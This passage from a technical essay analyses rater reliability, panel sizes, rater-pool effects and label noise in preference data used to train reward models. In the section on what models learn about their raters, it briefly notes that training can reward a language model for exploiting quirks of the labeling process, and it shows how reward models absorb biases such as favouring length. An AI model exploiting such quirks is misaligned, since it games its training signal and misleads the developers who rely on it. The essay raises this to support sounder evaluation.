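This ceiling doesn't show up in agreement figures, because shared errors make raters agree more. In the table below, quality accounts for 34% of the variance in one rater's scores, and different raters' errors correlate at 0.2. A researcher who measured the correlation between two raters would find 0.47 and mistake it for $r_1$.

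| Panel size | Reliability predicted from agreement | Share of variance from real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The prediction from agreement correctly forecasts how well two panels from the same pool would agree, but it doesn't measure how well either panel would judge quality. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 items in a test of second-language speech. For fluency, the reliability of one rater was 0.37, and that of the average of all 80 was about 0.98. If the raters shared a prejudice about accents, averaging their scores would barely reduce it.

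Another way to express the loss is to count how many independent raters a panel is worth:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This number can never exceed $1/\rho$, so when $\rho$ is 0.2, a panel of any size is worth fewer than five independent raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority answer of 100 people as the correct one. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, whereas the majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on 94%. When all nine agreed, they were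 still wrong 9% of the time.

The same thing happened when the judges compared pairs of responses. Nine judges gave only as much information as two independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

Kohli reports that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so people seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. But the comparison is biased in people's favor. Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most people chose, so a mistake most people made counted as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the 100 on each item, so the estimate can't capture dependence between particular raters. It reflects only that people disagree more on some items than on others.

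According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the accuracy a majority vote can reach depends on the items being judged. The majority of a large enough panel will be right on items where the evidence leads most people to the right answer, wrong where it misleads most people, and right half the time where it points neither way. Suppose the better response looks better in 80% of pairs, worse in 10%, and no different in the remaining 10%. Even the largest possible panel would then be right on only 85% of pairs.

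Adding raters makes the majority vote less accurate on misleading items. If each rater is right 40% of the time because the wrong response has more polished formatting, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

### Items that never settle

The majority-vote table also assumes that every item is equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of items are so clear that everyone agrees, and that people are evenly split on the rest. Two raters would again agree on 73% of pairs (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but a larger panel would not improve reliability, because one rater is enough for the clear items and even a panel of 101 would decide the others at random.

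Distinguishing this situation from the one in the table takes at least four votes per item. Three aren't enough because, with two possible answers, pairwise agreement determines how often three raters are unanimous, whatever the mix of easy and hard items. At 73% agreement, a panel of four would split two against two on about 11% of items if all items were equally hard, and on about 20% if the disagreement came entirely from evenly split items. A developer deciding whether to pay for bigger panels could first collect four or more votes on a few hundred items.

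Some items stay split even with 100 raters. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports collecting 100 new labels for each item in three language datasets, two of which had previously relied on five. In one of the three, people choose the better of two explanations, and Kohli's sample from it includes items on which the 100 people split 50-50.

Smaller majorities take more raters to detect. If 70% of all potential raters prefer Response A, a panel of 15 will have a majority for A about 95% of the time. Reaching the same probability takes about 65 raters if 60% prefer A, 270 if 55% do and 1,700 if 52% do. Learning that 52% of people prefer one of two poems would rarely justify paying for 1,700 opinions.

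In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), panels of 8 to 10 people rated pairs of responses presented as text or audio. The smallest panel that picked the same winner as the full panel, and kept picking it as more raters joined, averaged 2.9 people for text and 3.3 for audio. When the two responses were far apart, about two raters were enough. For the closest pairs of texts, one rater matched the full panel's choice 49% of the time, no better than chance.

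The researchers suggest three raters, or two when the gap is wide. That is probably too few to judge a single item. An average of about three means that many items needed more. A smaller panel can also match the full panel easily, because the full panel includes the smaller panel's ratings.

### Running a pilot first

All these calculations need a value for $r_1$, which nobody knows before the raters start work. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, solved this with a pilot. They wanted crowdworkers to rate 3,000 drawings, most of them by AI models, on a five-point scale for creativity and another for how recognizable the subject was. They set a minimum reliability of 0.75 for each drawing's average rating. Since 0.75/0.25 is 3, the number of raters is

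$$k = \frac{3\,(1 - r_1)}{r_1}$$

rounded up to a whole number. The pilot used the full procedure on 30 drawings and gave an $r_1$ of 0.33 for creativity and 0.42 for recognizability. At 0.33, seven raters would be enough.

Because an estimate from 30 drawings is uncertain, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender resampled the drawings to find a value that the true $r_1$ would exceed with 95% confidence. It was 0.21 for creativity and 0.29 for recognizability, which require 12 and 8 raters. They collected 12 ratings per drawing on each question, 72,000 in all, and had decided in advance to stop at 25 per drawing if the pilot went badly.

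In the full study, the average of 12 creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which corresponds to an $r_1$ of 0.25, well below the pilot's 0.33. Seven raters would have given only 0.70 and missed the target, so planning from the lower bound was worthwhile. It required 15,000 more ratings per question, though a larger pilot would have narrowed the uncertainty and might have made some of them unnecessary.

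## Differences between raters and the size of the rater pool

The formulas for panel size treat everything that affects a rating, other than the item's quality, as a single error term. This is enough to decide how many people should judge each item, but not which people to choose or how many raters the whole dataset needs. Those decisions depend on where the error comes from, because some of it comes from individual raters and recurs across the items they judge.

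### Four parts of a score

The score that rater $r$ gives item $i$ is the sum of an overall average and four other parts:

$$X_{ir} = \mu + q_i + s_r + t_{ir} + e_{ir}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all scores, and $q_i$ is how far the item's quality lies above or below it. The rater's strictness or leniency, $s_r$, shifts all of that person's scores by the same amount. The rater's particular reaction to the item is $t_{ir}$. A chemist, for example, may mark down an answer about solvents for a mistake that nobody else notices. The error $e_{ir}$ would change if the same person rated the item again, perhaps because they misread a sentence the first time.

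Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, is a method of estimating how much each part adds to the variance of the scores. Suppose three raters score four responses out of ten:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Response 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Response 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Response 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
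| Average | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Response 2 is 1 point better than average and Rater 1 is 1 point stricter than average, so quality and strictness alone would give a score of 6 + 1 − 1 = 6. Rater 1 gave 5, so the leftover is −1. Six of the twelve scores have a leftover of +1 or −1, and the other six have none. The squared leftovers add up to 6, and only six leftovers can vary freely once the averages are fixed, so their variance is 6 / 6 = 1.

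The leftovers also add to the variance of the averages, so their share must be subtracted. The response averages have a variance of 3.33. Each is an average of three scores, so leftovers contribute 0.33 and quality the remaining 3. The rater averages have a variance of 1, of which leftovers contribute 0.25 and strictness 0.75. Adding quality (3), strictness (0.75) and leftovers (1) gives a variance of 4.75 for one rater's score, with 63% from quality, 16% from strictness and 21% from leftovers.

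Strictness counts as error only for some purposes, so there are two coefficients for the average of $k$ raters:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_{te}/k} \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q + (\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{te})/k}$$

The relative coefficient, $E\rho^2$, applies when the same raters judge every item and only the ranking matters. The absolute coefficient, $\Phi$, applies when the score itself matters or when different items get different raters. In the example, the relative coefficient is 0.75 with one rater and 0.90 with three, while the absolute coefficient is 0.63 with one and 0.84 with three. Both fall when the items are alike. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), an evaluation of AI models, the relative coefficient for safety calibration was only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

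The leftover variance, $\sigma^2_{te}$, combines particular reactions with error, and a table with one score per cell can't separate them. More elaborate designs have the same limit. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) splits the variance of AI ratings into 31 components, for the patient, the AI model, three other features of the set-up and all their combinations. With one observation per combination, the component for all five factors together is still mixed with error.

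Cortes and Lawrence claim that half of a NeurIPS score is subjective, and they attribute the leftover variance of 1.27 to differences in expertise or perspective. But each reviewer scored a given paper only once, so the 1.27 also includes the effects of misreadings and moods. Some of the differences they call opinion might disappear if the same reviewers read the papers again.

Repeat ratings can separate a rater's particular reaction to a response from random error. If the squared difference between a rater's first and second scores for the same response averages 0.8, the error variance is half of that, or 0.4. In the example, the leftover variance is 1, so particular reactions would account for the other 0.6. Three scores from one person would then reduce the leftover variance to 0.73 (0.6 + 0.4/3), while one score from each of three people would reduce it to 0.33. Raters who remember their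 first answer will make the error look smaller than it is, so the second rating should come some time later.

### What cancels in a comparison

The same notation shows why pairwise comparison removes strictness but not taste. When one rater compares responses $A$ and $B$, $s_r$ drops out:

$$X_{Ar} - X_{Br} = (q_A - q_B) + (t_{Ar} - t_{Br}) + (e_{Ar} - e_{Br})$$

In the table, Response 2 is 2 points better than Response 3. If Rater 1 scored only Response 2 and Rater 3 scored only Response 3, Response 2 would get a 5 and Response 3 a 7, so the worse response would score higher. Any of the three raters would pick Response 2 if they compared both.

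Raters' reactions to particular responses still affect comparisons. Rater 1 puts Response 1 ahead of Response 2 by 3 points, while the other two raters see no difference. Rater 1 may care about something that Response 2 lacks, such as sources. Some raters also tend to prefer whichever response is on the left. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring either model, but the bias still adds noise.

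Raters also differ in how closely their choices follow quality. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each rater a number $\beta$, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. For the two football answers, with a gap of 1.5, a rater with $\beta = 1$ picks the Spain answer 82% of the time, and a rater with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 68% of the time. One number per rater is rather crude, since a programmer may judge code reliably but be close to guessing on poems. Liu and colleagues cite newer models in which $\beta$ varies with the type of prompt.

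### Who judges which items

In a crossed design, every rater judges every item, as in the table above. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used an almost fully crossed dataset on the safety of conversations with AI. Its 104 raters gave 36,050 of the 36,400 possible ratings of 350 conversations. With the same number of raters, a crossed preference dataset of 40,000 items would need more than four million judgments.

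In a nested design, each item has its own raters. Grant review is often nearly nested. Mutz and colleagues report that 18,357 reviewers wrote 23,977 reviews at the Austrian Science Fund, or about 1.3 each. If a reviewer who appears only once gives a low score, we can't tell from the data whether the reviewer was strict or the proposal was poor. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* describes the same problem for students in clinical settings, where each student has different raters. In nested designs, raters' strictness and their reactions to particular items merge into one component, and only the absolute coefficient is available.

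Some overlap between raters is enough to estimate how strict each one is. The 1,474 reviewers at NeurIPS in 2014 gave around 6,000 scores, about four each, so Cortes and Lawrence could compare each reviewer with others who had read the same papers. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2003), in *A multilevel cross-classified modelling approach to peer review of grant proposals*, did something similar for the Australian Research Council, where 34% of the assessors had judged more than one proposal. Single-rater reliability was 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 in science. In science, assessors who rated fewer proposals gave higher scores, apparently because they had fewer proposals to compare. A rater's strictness may therefore depend partly on how much they have read.

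ICLR's public scores don't link a reviewer's scores across papers, so Huang had to count differences in reviewers' strictness as noise. Huang estimated that paper quality accounts for 38% to 58% of the variance in scores, depending on the year. The 2014 NeurIPS figure is 46% when strictness is also counted as noise.

A batched design lies between crossed and nested designs. A developer might divide 40,000 items into 800 batches of 50 and have three people judge every item in a batch. Items in the same batch are then judged equally strictly, but a whole batch can get low ratings because its three raters are harsh. The two panels in the PADMÉ study, which judged different pairs, are hard to compare for the same reason. Including a few of the same items in every batch would make it possible to compare batches, as would moving raters between them.

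| Design | Reliability of three raters in the example | What the data can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater judges every item | 0.90 | Particular reactions and error |
| Each item has its own raters | 0.84 | Strictness, particular reactions and error |
| Batches share raters | 0.90 within a batch, 0.84 between batches | A batch's quality and its raters' strictness, unless batches overlap |

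With one label per item, we can't separate a rater's taste from the item's quality. Suppose the only rater of the two goldfish poems picks Claude's. Claude's poem may be better, or this rater may dislike rhyme, and the label would be the same either way. A second label from the same person would help rule out a slip, but only labels from other people can show whether the preference is widely shared.

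A developer who records which rater gave each label can still learn about general habits. If one rater picks the longer response on 75% of 1,000 randomly assigned items and the other raters do so on 60%, that rater favours length. But if the same rater labels all the poems, the developer can't tell even a general habit from the quality of the poems. Random assignment avoids this problem and takes little effort, except where items need specialists. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, sends programming items to programmers, so only some of its 6,400 raters label any one subject.

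### The Australian reader trial

Funders can have the same few raters read every proposal. The Australian Research Council tried this in psychology and education in 1997, when a small number of senior academics each read every proposal in their subdiscipline. *A new reader trial approach to peer review in funding research grants* (Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond, 2006) compared the results with the traditional process of 1996, in which 6,233 assessors had reviewed 2,989 proposals across all fields. The reliability of scores for the research project rose from 0.475 to 0.643, and for the researcher from 0.572 to 0.881.

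*Peer review in the funding of research in higher education* reports that proposals in the traditional process had an average of 4.3 external reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that process would have needed about nine such reviewers per proposal to match the readers' reliability on the project scores, and about 24 to match it on the researcher scores.

Equal strictness probably explains only a small part of this. For it to explain all of it, with as many readers per proposal as there used to be reviewers, differences in strictness would have to make up about 40% of the variance in individual traditional reviewers' project scores and over 60% in their researcher scores. At NeurIPS they made up 9%. The trial also covered two fields instead of all of them, and its readers were senior people who had seen enough proposals to know what a typical one looks like. The traditional process had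 also included assessors nominated by the applicants, whose ratings *Improving the peer-review process for grant applications* (Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond, 2008) describes as inflated, unreliable and invalid. Dropping these assessors might have raised reliability even without a reader system.

*Peer review in the assessment and funding of research* (Jayasinghe, 2003) recommended a smaller, more carefully selected core of reviewers for each field and more reviews per proposal. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues, 2022) found that giving each proposal more reviewers and each reviewer more proposals raised reliability, but warned of reviewer fatigue.

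The more serious problem is that the tastes of the same few readers now decide the outcomes for a whole field. Suppose a third of academics distrust interview studies, and a field receives 30 proposals for them. If each proposal gets three separate reviewers, about eight of the 30 will face a hostile majority. If the same three readers judge all 30, there is about a 26% chance that every proposal faces a hostile majority and a 74% chance that none does. The average is the same, but the reader system concentrates the hostile majorities in the same years and on the same kind of research.

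A developer who relies on a small, well-trained team of raters takes the same risk with a whole dataset, though a funder can at least appoint different readers the next year.

### Labels per item and people in the pool

The number of labels per item and the number of people in the pool are separate choices, and a dataset can have many labels from very few people. Suppose half of all users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and everybody is perfectly consistent. A developer draws 40 raters at random. The share who prefer short answers will be within

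$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.15$$

of one half in about 95% of such pools, so the pool can easily lean 60 to 40 in either direction. Asking each rater to judge 1,000 items produces 40,000 labels and almost no extra information about how users as a whole are divided. With 1,000 people, the margin is about 3 percentage points.

| Dataset | Labels per item | People in the pool | Margin for an evenly split opinion |
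|---|---|---|---|
| PADMÉ | 3 | 6 | about 40 points |
| InstructGPT | Usually 1 | about 40 | about 15 points |
| MultiPref | 4 | 227 | about 7 points |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5 | over 6,400 | about 1 point |

These margins are valid only if every rater contributes equally and the pool is a random sample of users. Neither is true in practice. Screened contractors differ from users in ways that recruiting more contractors would not correct.

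Unequal contributions shrink the effective size of the pool. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 writers. One person wrote 24% of the questions and four others wrote another 29%. If $w_j$ is person $j$'s share of the work, the pool is equivalent to $1/\sum w_j^2$ people who contribute equally. The shares of the five busiest writers are enough to bring OpenBookQA's effective pool below 13 people.

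Most real preferences are less fixed than the preference for short answers in this example, but even weak habits matter when each person supplies many labels. If stable differences between people account for only 5% of the variance in votes on some question, 40,000 votes from 40 people carry as much information as about 785 independent votes. The same number of votes from 1,000 people would carry as much as about 13,600.

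Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved a version of this for reward models. They bound the gap between a model's average error on its training labels and its average error on the whole population of users. With $m$ raters who give $n$ labels each, the main term of the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

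where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the model's error varies from label to label for one rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much its average error varies between raters. More labels per person shrink only the first part, so with a fixed number of raters the bound never reaches zero. For a fixed number of labels, it is lowest when every label comes from a newly drawn person.

Most of the benefit comes well before the extreme of one label per person. If $V_{\text{between}}$ is a tenth of the total, spreading 40,000 labels over 1,000 people instead of 40 shrinks the main term by a factor of about 4.5. Going from 1,000 people to 40,000 shrinks it by only another factor of 2.2. Collecting one label per person would also be inconvenient. Each recruit needs instructions and perhaps training, and a developer can't check the consistency of someone who answers once. Barreto and colleagues' own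 reward model, which adapts to individual users, requires a record of which labels came from the same person.

They tested the theory on simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The adaptive model predicted the choices of 500 new users better as the number of training raters grew. This confirms the theory's arithmetic, but real people's preferences are unlikely to be this simple.

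### What models learn about their raters

Early evidence that models learn individual habits comes from people who wrote examples rather than judged them. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on OpenBookQA and two other datasets. When they added the writer's identity to each question, accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model could also often identify a question's writer from the text alone. In all five trials, when they held out all the questions by five less active writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size.

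Geva and colleagues tested whether the new writers' questions were simply harder. For each of the most active writers, they moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in CommonsenseQA, another question set, so difficulty was not the main cause. In MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 writers, the same step made little difference.

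Raters who only choose between two responses leave far fewer traces in the data, and differences between them seem to affect reward models less. OpenAI divided InstructGPT's raters into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating through all five. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports an accuracy of 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for held-out raters. (The appendix swaps the two labels, apparently by mistake.) A loss of under 3 points is reassuring, but the held-out raters had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test measures how well the reward model predicts the preferences of other InstructGPT contractors, not those of users.

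Orlikowski and colleagues tested newer models on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, who had judged texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. Including a rater's identity number considerably improved predictions of that person's ratings of new texts, but not predictions for people who were not in the training data. An identity number can't be expected to help with new people, but age, gender, race and education didn't help either. Those details had helped with familiar raters mainly when the combination was unique and so identified the person. A developer therefore can't make up for a small pool by recording its members' demographics.

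Orlikowski and colleagues gave the model the rater's identity, which ordinary reward models don't receive. Some models for subjective labels go further and have a separate output for each rater on top of a shared network. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys these models. An ordinary reward model has one output for everyone, so it can't reproduce 40 different tastes. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves what it can learn instead by splitting each rater's bias into the average bias of all the raters and that person's deviation from it. The model can learn the average as part of the reward because it depends only on the prompt and the response, but the deviation depends on who the rater was, which the model isn't given.

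In a small pool, that average depends partly on who happened to join. If 26 of 40 raters prefer short answers, the reward model will learn that short answers are better, even if users are evenly divided. The proof also assumes that the prompt doesn't reveal who the rater is. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts in 2022, so a model trained on their choices could in principle have recognized a prolific worker's writing style and learned to associate it with that worker's preferences.

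As in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, testing with the same raters can't detect any of this. OpenAI's researchers called the practice "perilous" in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, because training can reward a language model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process, and the evaluation would then reward it for them again. Geva and colleagues recommend that test data come from people who did not contribute to the training data. For a preference dataset, that means setting aside some raters as well as some items before training begins.

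## What rater error does to a reward model

Some rater mistakes are random, such as misclicks. They make a reward model learn more slowly, but more data can make up for them. Other mistakes correlate with a feature of the responses, such as length. The reward model then learns to give higher scores for that feature, and more labels from the same raters don't help.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a perfectly accurate rater would choose Response A with probability $p$, and a real rater records the opposite choice with probability $e$. The label is then "A" with probability

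$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Raters who agree on 73% of pairs are each wrong about 16% of the time if their mistakes are independent. In the football example, the Spain answer had a 1.5-point reward advantage and an 82% chance of winning. With a 16% error rate, it wins 72% of the time, and the fitted gap falls to about 0.9. As long as raters are right more often than wrong, the win rate with errors, $p'$, is above one half whenever the error-free rate, $p$, is, so the Spain answer still has the higher reward.

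Rater error shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones. If accurate raters would choose a response 99% of the time, its true advantage is 4.6, but the noisy labels give only about 1.6. No response can win more than 84% of the labels when 16% of them are wrong, so the reward model underestimates how bad the worst responses are.

Noise also raises the number of labels needed. It brings $p'$ closer to one half by a factor of $1-2e$, while the chance variation in a set of votes falls only with the square root of their number, so reaching the same precision takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. If raters' errors are independent, $(1-2e)^2$ is the kappa between two raters, and the multiplier is one divided by kappa. For closely matched responses, that means 2.2 times as many labels at 73% agreement and 3.8 times as many at 63%. Estimating a gap of 1.5 at 73% agreement takes about three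 times as many labels as it would without noise.

A developer who knows $e$ can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corrected penalty for Direct Preference Optimization:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

$L_{\text{recorded}}$ is the usual penalty for the recorded label, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the penalty for the opposite label. At an error rate of 16%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.24 and the reversed label −0.24. The correction removes the bias but not the need for extra data, and it fails at $e = 0.5$, where the labels carry no information. The guide suggests that real error rates mostly lie between 5% and 20%. If all disagreement were error, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%.

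### Mistakes that follow a feature

Suppose raters judge quality, $q$, correctly but also lean towards length, $\ell$:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

This has the same form as the logistic regression that Liu and colleagues describe, so the reward model learns $b$ as the value of length. The labels don't show whether raters prefer long answers for good reasons or by mistake. The model would likewise learn to reward a confident tone if raters mistook it for knowledge.

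Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices then gives the longer response a bonus of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, when the correct bonus is 0. With 100 such pairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.40. With 40,000 pairs it shrinks to ±0.02, but the extra data don't remove the bonus.

Extra raters don't correct the length bias either. A majority of three would pick the longer response 65% of the time, which raises the length bonus to 0.61. The advantage of a better response also grows. A response that wins 70% of individual votes wins 78% of majority votes, which raises its advantage from 0.85 to 1.29. The length bonus is a little under half of that advantage with either one rater or three.

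Some mistakes are random in direction but more common on certain items. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content and on how the two responses compare. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly assumes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. If fewer than half the labels are wrong on every kind of item, the reward model still scores the better response higher, but the gaps between scores shrink unevenly. With error rates of 10% on factual questions and 30% on programming, a true gap of 1.5 would shrink to 1.1 for factual questions and 0.5 for programming. The language model would then gain less reward for improving its programming.

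Raters may also have no firm view of some pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had not chosen on the next page and asked them to explain why they preferred it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star", then praised the accuracy of the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet.

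The experiment suggests that many choices are weakly held, and participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. It doesn't measure how often raters are wrong, since ordinary labeling software records the original click and doesn't swap choices. Participants may also have missed swaps because of poor memory.

### One label per item or three

If rater errors are random and new items are free, it is better to label many items once each than fewer items three times each. At 73% agreement, labeling each item once requires 2.2 items for every one that perfect raters would need. A majority of three raters is right 93% of the time, which reduces this to 1.35 items. But each item then needs three labels, so the total is about 4.0 labels instead of 2.2.

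New items may cost something, however. Let $c$ be the cost of a new item, measured in labels. The two plans cost the same when

$$2.17\,(1 + c) = 1.35\,(3 + c)$$

which gives a $c$ of about 2.3. Above that, three labels per item are cheaper.

| Pairwise agreement | Labels needed, one per item | Labels needed, three per item | Item cost above which three are cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 6.3 | 9.3 | 1.0 label |
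| 63% | 3.8 | 6.1 | 1.3 labels |
| 68% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 labels |
| 73% | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 labels |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 labels |

The middle columns are multiples of the number of labels that perfect raters would need. If a label costs $5 and raters agree on 73% of pairs, the break-even price of a new item is about $11. Two short responses from a language model cost far less than that, so one label per item is usually better when a developer has plenty of prompts. Three labels make more sense when a specialist must write each prompt, or when each item is a record of several hours' work by an AI agent.

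The calculation assumes that all raters are equally accurate, that their mistakes are independent and equally common on every item, and that all disagreement is error. It also assumes closely matched responses. If perfect raters would split 82% to 18%, the break-even cost at 73% agreement falls from 2.3 labels to about 1.3. Shared mistakes raise the break-even cost, because a second and third rater then add less.

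In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate how many labels it takes to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of raters who prefer one response in a pair. For shares between 30% and 70%, it takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the share and the confidence required. They rightly call this unaffordable. But training a reward model doesn't require an accurate estimate for each pair, because the model combines information from many pairs.

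They suggest training only on pairs to which a first reward model gives clearly different scores. To check that such pairs are easier to judge, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's dataset 12 times each. It gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half of the 20% of pairs with the largest score differences, but on fewer than 40% of the 20% with the smallest. Filtering this way removes many doubtful labels, but also the examples that could teach the reward model to make fine distinctions.

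### Relabeling before reward models

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied this choice long before RLHF, using simulated raters on 12 standard datasets. The model was a decision tree, which classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no questions. When raters were right 60% of the time and a new item cost as much as three labels, five labels per item beat one on 11 datasets and tied on the other. This is consistent with the break-even formula, which gives five such raters as worth paying for once a new item costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a label.

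Sheng and colleagues also found a case that the formula rules out. On a dataset about mushrooms, relabeling 100 existing examples worked better than adding new ones, even though the new ones were free. Adding new examples worked better when raters were right 80% of the time and there were 50 starting examples.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) offer an explanation in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*. A flexible model can memorize individual labels, including wrong ones, so it benefits more from clean labels than the formula predicts. They simulated a budget of 500 labels from raters who were right 75% of the time. Logistic regression did best with one label per item, while decision trees did better with several. The advantage of relabeling disappeared as the budget grew. For a decision tree, single labels overtook repeated ones at about 60,000 labels, or at about 4,000 when raters were right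 only 55% of the time.

In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) showed that a developer can estimate each rater's accuracy from one label per item by checking how often the rater disagrees with the model being trained. This works only if each rater labels enough items and the dataset records who gave each label. They also proved that when raters are accurate enough, labeling many items once is better than labeling fewer items repeatedly, and they confirmed their method's benefit on image datasets.

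It is unclear which of these simple models a reward model resembles. Its last layer is a logistic regression, which favours single labels. But developers usually train the whole network, which has enough parameters to memorize wrong labels. Training on each label only once limits this memorization.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Several experiments test reward models by reversing some of the labels. Wu trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on all 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, it still picked the preferred response more than 61% of the time.

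The average reward gap shrank much faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula for random error predicts that small gaps halve at 25% and larger gaps sooner. The smaller model's result fit this prediction, but the larger model was more robust than predicted.

Random errors also made the smaller model rely more on length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. With unlimited data, random errors should instead reduce the influence of length along with that of every other feature. A plausible explanation is that length is easier to learn from noisy labels than accuracy or relevance. If so, random errors strengthen whatever systematic bias the labels already contain.

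Wu also reversed the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the clear ones did much less damage. This is hard to explain with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a wrong label on a clear pair shifts the rewards most. The test is also harsher than real labeling, because it made every label in the group wrong, whereas raters who can't tell two responses apart are still right half the time. The result needs repeating before developers use it to decide where to pay for extra raters.

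*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random. A random label is right about half the time, so this corresponds to reversing roughly 25% of the labels. Moving labels by a step or so on a graded scale had little effect, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained four models on each. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and Shen and colleagues call the datasets "extremely noise invariant". That description is too generous, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, and the model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% would leave about 67%, a modest loss.

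As the formula implies, their models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased. This made some models better calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. On UltraFeedback, reversing 30% of the labels reduced the average mismatch from 0.183 to 0.086. The noise happened to correct some of the original models' overconfidence.

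Accuracy is a poor way to detect random error because it depends only on which response scores higher, not on how much higher. Large errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

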